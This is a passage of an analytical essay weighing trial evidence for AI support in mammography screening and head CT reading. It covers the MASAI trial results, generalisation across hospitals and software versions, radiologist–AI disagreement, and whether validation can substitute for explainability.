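The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would count as non-inferior if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met this standard. The interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the expert panel calls the 12% reduction non-significant.

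The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity rises when screening detects more cancers, even if just as many appear later. If the AI group had kept the control group's 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Roughly two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, some of which might never have harmed the women. Lång and colleagues raised this concern about the in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue, because there were 60 with AI and 38 without in the interim analysis. The expert panel is more optimistic, since most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that hadn't reached the lymph nodes.

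AI also reduced the number of readings by 44.3% in the interim analysis, from 83,231 to 46,345. So a system that shows only scores and marks can save a great deal of work without making screening much less safe, and may improve it. In 2023, Hatherley and colleagues could point to a lack of evidence that even the most accurate systems benefited patients. That objection is now weaker, at least for mammography, although MASAI didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

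The trial had no group whose radiologists saw explanations, so it can't show whether explanations would have helped. It also doesn't isolate how radiologists responded to the AI's mistakes. Lång and colleagues deliberately let the scores influence the radiologists, expecting them to be more cautious with high-risk examinations and less so with low-risk ones. They saw no sign of harmful automation bias because the false-positive rate didn't change. But that rate doesn't include cancers a radiologist overlooked because of a low score, and the overall rate of interval cancers doesn't separate these from cancers nobody could have seen.

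### AI for head CT scans

Location marks didn't prevent false alarms in a reader study of head CT. Novak, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)*, tested qER, a commercial tool that lists abnormalities such as bleeding or a skull fracture and highlights them on the scan. Ten radiologists, 15 emergency clinicians and 5 radiographers read 150 scans without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with it.

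Sensitivity for critical abnormalities rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, while specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. The AUC, the study's main outcome, didn't change significantly (p = 0.076). Novak and colleagues conclude that readers had become more willing to call a scan abnormal, without getting better overall at telling abnormal scans from normal ones. Readers did improve on some individual findings, such as bleeding inside the skull, for which the AUC rose from 0.853 to 0.956.

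Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients scanned in an emergency department have a critical abnormality. If the study's results applied there, clinicians would find about 7 more of these patients and raise about 50 more false alarms. This could be worthwhile when a missed haemorrhage may be fatal and a false alarm takes a radiologist a few minutes to check, but it would not be if each false alarm led to a transfer to another hospital.

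The tool helped some groups more than others. Emergency clinicians using AI reached a sensitivity similar to that of radiologists without it, while radiologists using AI didn't get significantly better at detecting critical abnormalities. All the readers worked without AI first, and nearly two-thirds of the scans were abnormal, so the figures may not hold in routine work. The tool's maker, Qure.ai, supported the study and employed some of its authors.

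Novak and colleagues think readers used the highlighting as a prompt to look again but couldn't dismiss enough of the false marks. A more informative output might have helped them dismiss more, but the study doesn't test this because every reader saw the same display. It also doesn't measure whether any patient would have been better off.

### New hospitals, scanners and software versions

MASAI tested one version of one AI system with one type of mammography machine, and the radiologists all worked at a single reading centre. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* adds that the trial collected no data on race or ethnicity. Hospitals elsewhere have to decide how far the result applies to them.

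The developer had calibrated the AI to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but even in the trial, only 7.2% of those in the interim analysis scored 10. Although this did no obvious harm, a similar shift at another hospital could change how many women get a second reader.

The head CT tool is a clearer warning. Its AUC for mass effect (bleeding or swelling that displaces brain tissue) was 0.922 in an earlier test on 491 scans from India, but only 0.604 on the Oxford scans that Novak and colleagues used. The patients may have differed, or the experts may have labelled the scans by different standards. Most of the tool's other results were similar to the earlier ones, so an overall accuracy figure could easily have hidden this drop.

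The same question arises when a hospital updates the software of a system it already uses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's procedure, the newer version would send 64 more of every 1,000 such cancers to a second reader. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

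This update improved the system, but the next one may not. Running a new trial for every version is unrealistic, since MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and its main result did not come out until January 2026. Lång and colleagues plan to rerun updated software on the trial's stored mammograms, and want hospitals to monitor the systems they use. Rerunning the images shows how the scores change, but not how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

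Knowing what a model relies on would make it easier to predict where a trial's results will hold. For example, a hospital that knew its skin-cancer model reacted to surgical ink would expect errors wherever doctors mark moles before photographing them. Without that knowledge, the hospital has to test the model on its own patients and hope the sample includes the cases where the model fails.

### When the radiologist and the AI disagree about one patient

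Suppose a radiologist sees a spiculated mass on a mammogram the AI scored 3. In MASAI's interim analysis, screening found cancer in 6 of the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, or about 1 in 5,000. But that figure covers all women with low scores, most of whom presumably had no such mass.

To estimate this woman's risk, the radiologist would need to know how much more common such a mass is among low-scoring women with cancer than among those without it. If it is 500 times as common, her probability of cancer rises from about 0.02% to about 9%, and BI-RADS would normally recommend a biopsy. If it is only 50 times as common, the probability is about 1%, below the usual 2% threshold for biopsy. The trial doesn't provide this ratio, so its average benefit can't settle the disagreement.

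If the program named the signs it found, she could see whether it had classified the edge as smooth or reported no mass. A score of 3 doesn't distinguish between the two.

High scores cause the same difficulty. In MASAI, 28% of the strongest warnings led to a cancer diagnosis at screening. That rate is a good reason to examine such cases closely, but a radiologist can't use it to identify the false alarms. The interim analysis also couldn't show whether the radiologists were right to clear 301 women despite such a warning, because cancers they had missed might not yet have appeared.

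Disagreements are even harder when the AI works as a separate reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had found anything. This design prevents the AI from influencing the first readings. But when only the AI has flagged a case, the people at the meeting must judge whether the suspicion is justified, and the reasons for it would be especially useful.

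### What validation can replace

People want checkable AI for several purposes, and validation serves some of them better than others.

A trial can establish that a system misses 10% of cancers, but it can't catch individual errors, and someone still has to find the missed cancers. In the MASAI trial, radiologists looked at every mammogram, so the good results came from the AI and the radiologists together. These results are evidence for keeping a human reader, but they don't show that the reader needs the AI's reasons, since the radiologists dismissed hundreds of warnings by examining the images themselves.

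Some proposals would remove that reader. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian plan in which AI reads first and only high-risk examinations go to a radiologist. In a retrospective study, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Nobody would check the AI's decisions for the women it cleared, so their safety would depend entirely on validation and monitoring. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the wider debate, finds a compelling case against autonomous opaque algorithms, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

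Testing a model at a new hospital can reveal that its accuracy has dropped, even if nobody knows why. But some faults may not reduce accuracy. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues found that a model predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care and fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care could have sent patients with asthma home. A trial of the model for that purpose would probably have exposed the fault, but only after some patients had been harmed. A doctor who could read the model's rules could have objected before the trial began.

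A trial helps a hospital defend its decision to buy a system, but it doesn't help a radiologist explain why she cleared a particular woman. She can give her own reading of the image in BI-RADS terms, whether or not the AI gave an explanation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that explanations can also help clinicians justify decisions they made with AI. That is safe only if the clinician has confirmed the signs described in the explanation. Otherwise, she may be justifying her decision with signs that aren't in the image.

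Patients may care more about results than about reasons. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less likely to prioritise explanations over accuracy in healthcare than in other areas. A woman invited for screening could reasonably be satisfied to hear that, in a large trial, interval cancers were at most slightly more common with AI, and perhaps less common. If she is recalled, she will probably want to know what the radiologist saw. If the radiologist saw nothing and is following a score, she can truthfully be told only that the computer rated her mammogram as high-risk and that nobody can say why.
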